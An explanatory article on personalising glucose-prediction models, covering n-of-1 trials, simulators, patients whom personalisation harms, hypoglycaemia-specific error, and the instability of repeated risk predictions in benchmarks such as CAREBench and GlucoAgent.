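An n-of-1 trial compares two treatments in the same patient. The patient alternates between them over several pairs of periods, with the order randomised within each pair. The average difference in outcomes estimates the effect of one treatment relative to the other in that person. An ordinary trial can't do this, because a patient who improves on a drug might have improved anyway.

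However, these trials take a long time. Suppose a patient's weekly average glucose varies with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL even when treatment stays the same. After four pairs of weeks, the 95% interval for the difference between treatments would extend about 22 mg/dL on either side of the estimate. Even if the treatments were identical, all four pairs would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. Researchers can partially pool the results of many such trials, which narrows the intervals but pulls the estimates for unusual patients towards the average. The method also requires a stable condition and a treatment whose effect appears quickly and wears off before the next period, so it can't show whether a drug prevents death.

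A glucose simulator is faster and safer than testing dose changes on a real patient, because researchers can run the same virtual patient with two doses and know the true effect. Like other simulations with known causes, it is better at exposing a bad model than at proving a good one. Shen and Kleinberg cite a network whose 30-minute prediction error was 9.4 mg/dL on simulated data and 21.1 mg/dL on ten real patients. The records used to fit a simulator to one patient also reflect the pump's usual dosing, so the fitted simulator may be less relevant than it looks. Researchers can sensibly use it to reject models that get the direction of a dose change's effect wrong, before anyone tries a small change under supervision.

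### Patients who do worse

Average error can fall even when personalisation makes predictions worse for some patients. To find these patients, researchers need to run the personalised and common models on the same later days and compare their errors for each patient. If personalisation made no difference, about half the patients would still seem worse off by chance, so researchers need to repeat the comparison over a second period to see whether the same people do badly again. A developer can keep the common model as the default until the personalised one has outperformed it on later data, much as AutoAdapt does for hospitals.

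Published results suggest which groups to check. When Shen and Kleinberg started with two days of data, the average error was 12.6 mg/dL for people with highly variable glucose and 10.9 for the others. With ten days, the errors were 10.5 and 10.1. Jeffries and colleagues found that every model was markedly less accurate for people under 20. *Predicting postprandial glucose excursions to personalize dietary interventions for type-2 diabetes management* used about six days of personal data to predict glucose spikes after meals. Individual F1 scores ranged from 20% to 100%, but this range doesn't show how many people would have had better predictions from a common model.

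Forecast error is also an incomplete measure of harm. In Zghal and colleagues' study, the adolescent with the largest 30-minute error (35.7 mg/dL) was forecast to have normal glucose when it was actually dangerously low in about 1% of predictions. For another adolescent, whose error was 23.1 mg/dL, this happened in 9.8% of predictions. In MetaboNet-Bench, extending the recent trend in a straight line was the least accurate method overall at 30 minutes, but the most accurate when glucose turned out to be very low. Comparing methods only on those very low readings favours methods that often forecast extremes, so the comparison should include a count of false alarms.

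### Predictions that jump between readings

Repeated predictions can also be hard to use because they change for no good reason. If a patient's risk goes from 48% to 53% and back within ten minutes, an alert set at 50% turns on and off although the patient is much the same. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, introduce CAREBench, which measures this on six hospital prediction tasks. They take all pairs of predictions up to ten minutes apart and calculate

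instability = average of |change in risk| / time between the predictions

The paper also reports how often a patient's predicted risk crosses 50%. For dangerously high potassium, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on patient records had an AUROC of 0.81, and its predictions crossed that threshold 1.7 times per patient. Another version, which first forecasts the record's next events, had an AUROC of 0.78 and 0.3 crossings per patient. A nurse would probably notice the difference in crossings more than the difference in AUROC. Qwen3-32B, a general language model, had 2.8 crossings per patient. The paper's instability values are less reliable than the ranking suggests, because its main results give Qwen3-32B a value of 11.68 for low glucose but its appendix gives 0.25.

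Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't distinguish a needless jump in predicted risk from a justified one. When a patient suddenly deteriorates, their predicted risk should rise sharply. The model that gives patients A and B the same score every day would be perfectly stable, so instability is informative only alongside the AUROC within each patient.

Personalisation can also make forecasts jump. Weekly retraining can change a forecast overnight, which developers can check by running the old and new versions on the same readings. Sun and colleagues' system, GlucoAgent, uses a language model to write a new program for every forecast, drawing on meals, heart rate and past glucose. It had a lower error than Chronos-2 with similar information (16.4 against 17.2 mg/dL at 30 minutes), but two consecutive forecasts may differ because the program has changed. Running it several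 times on the same record would show how much forecasts vary because of the program rather than the patient.
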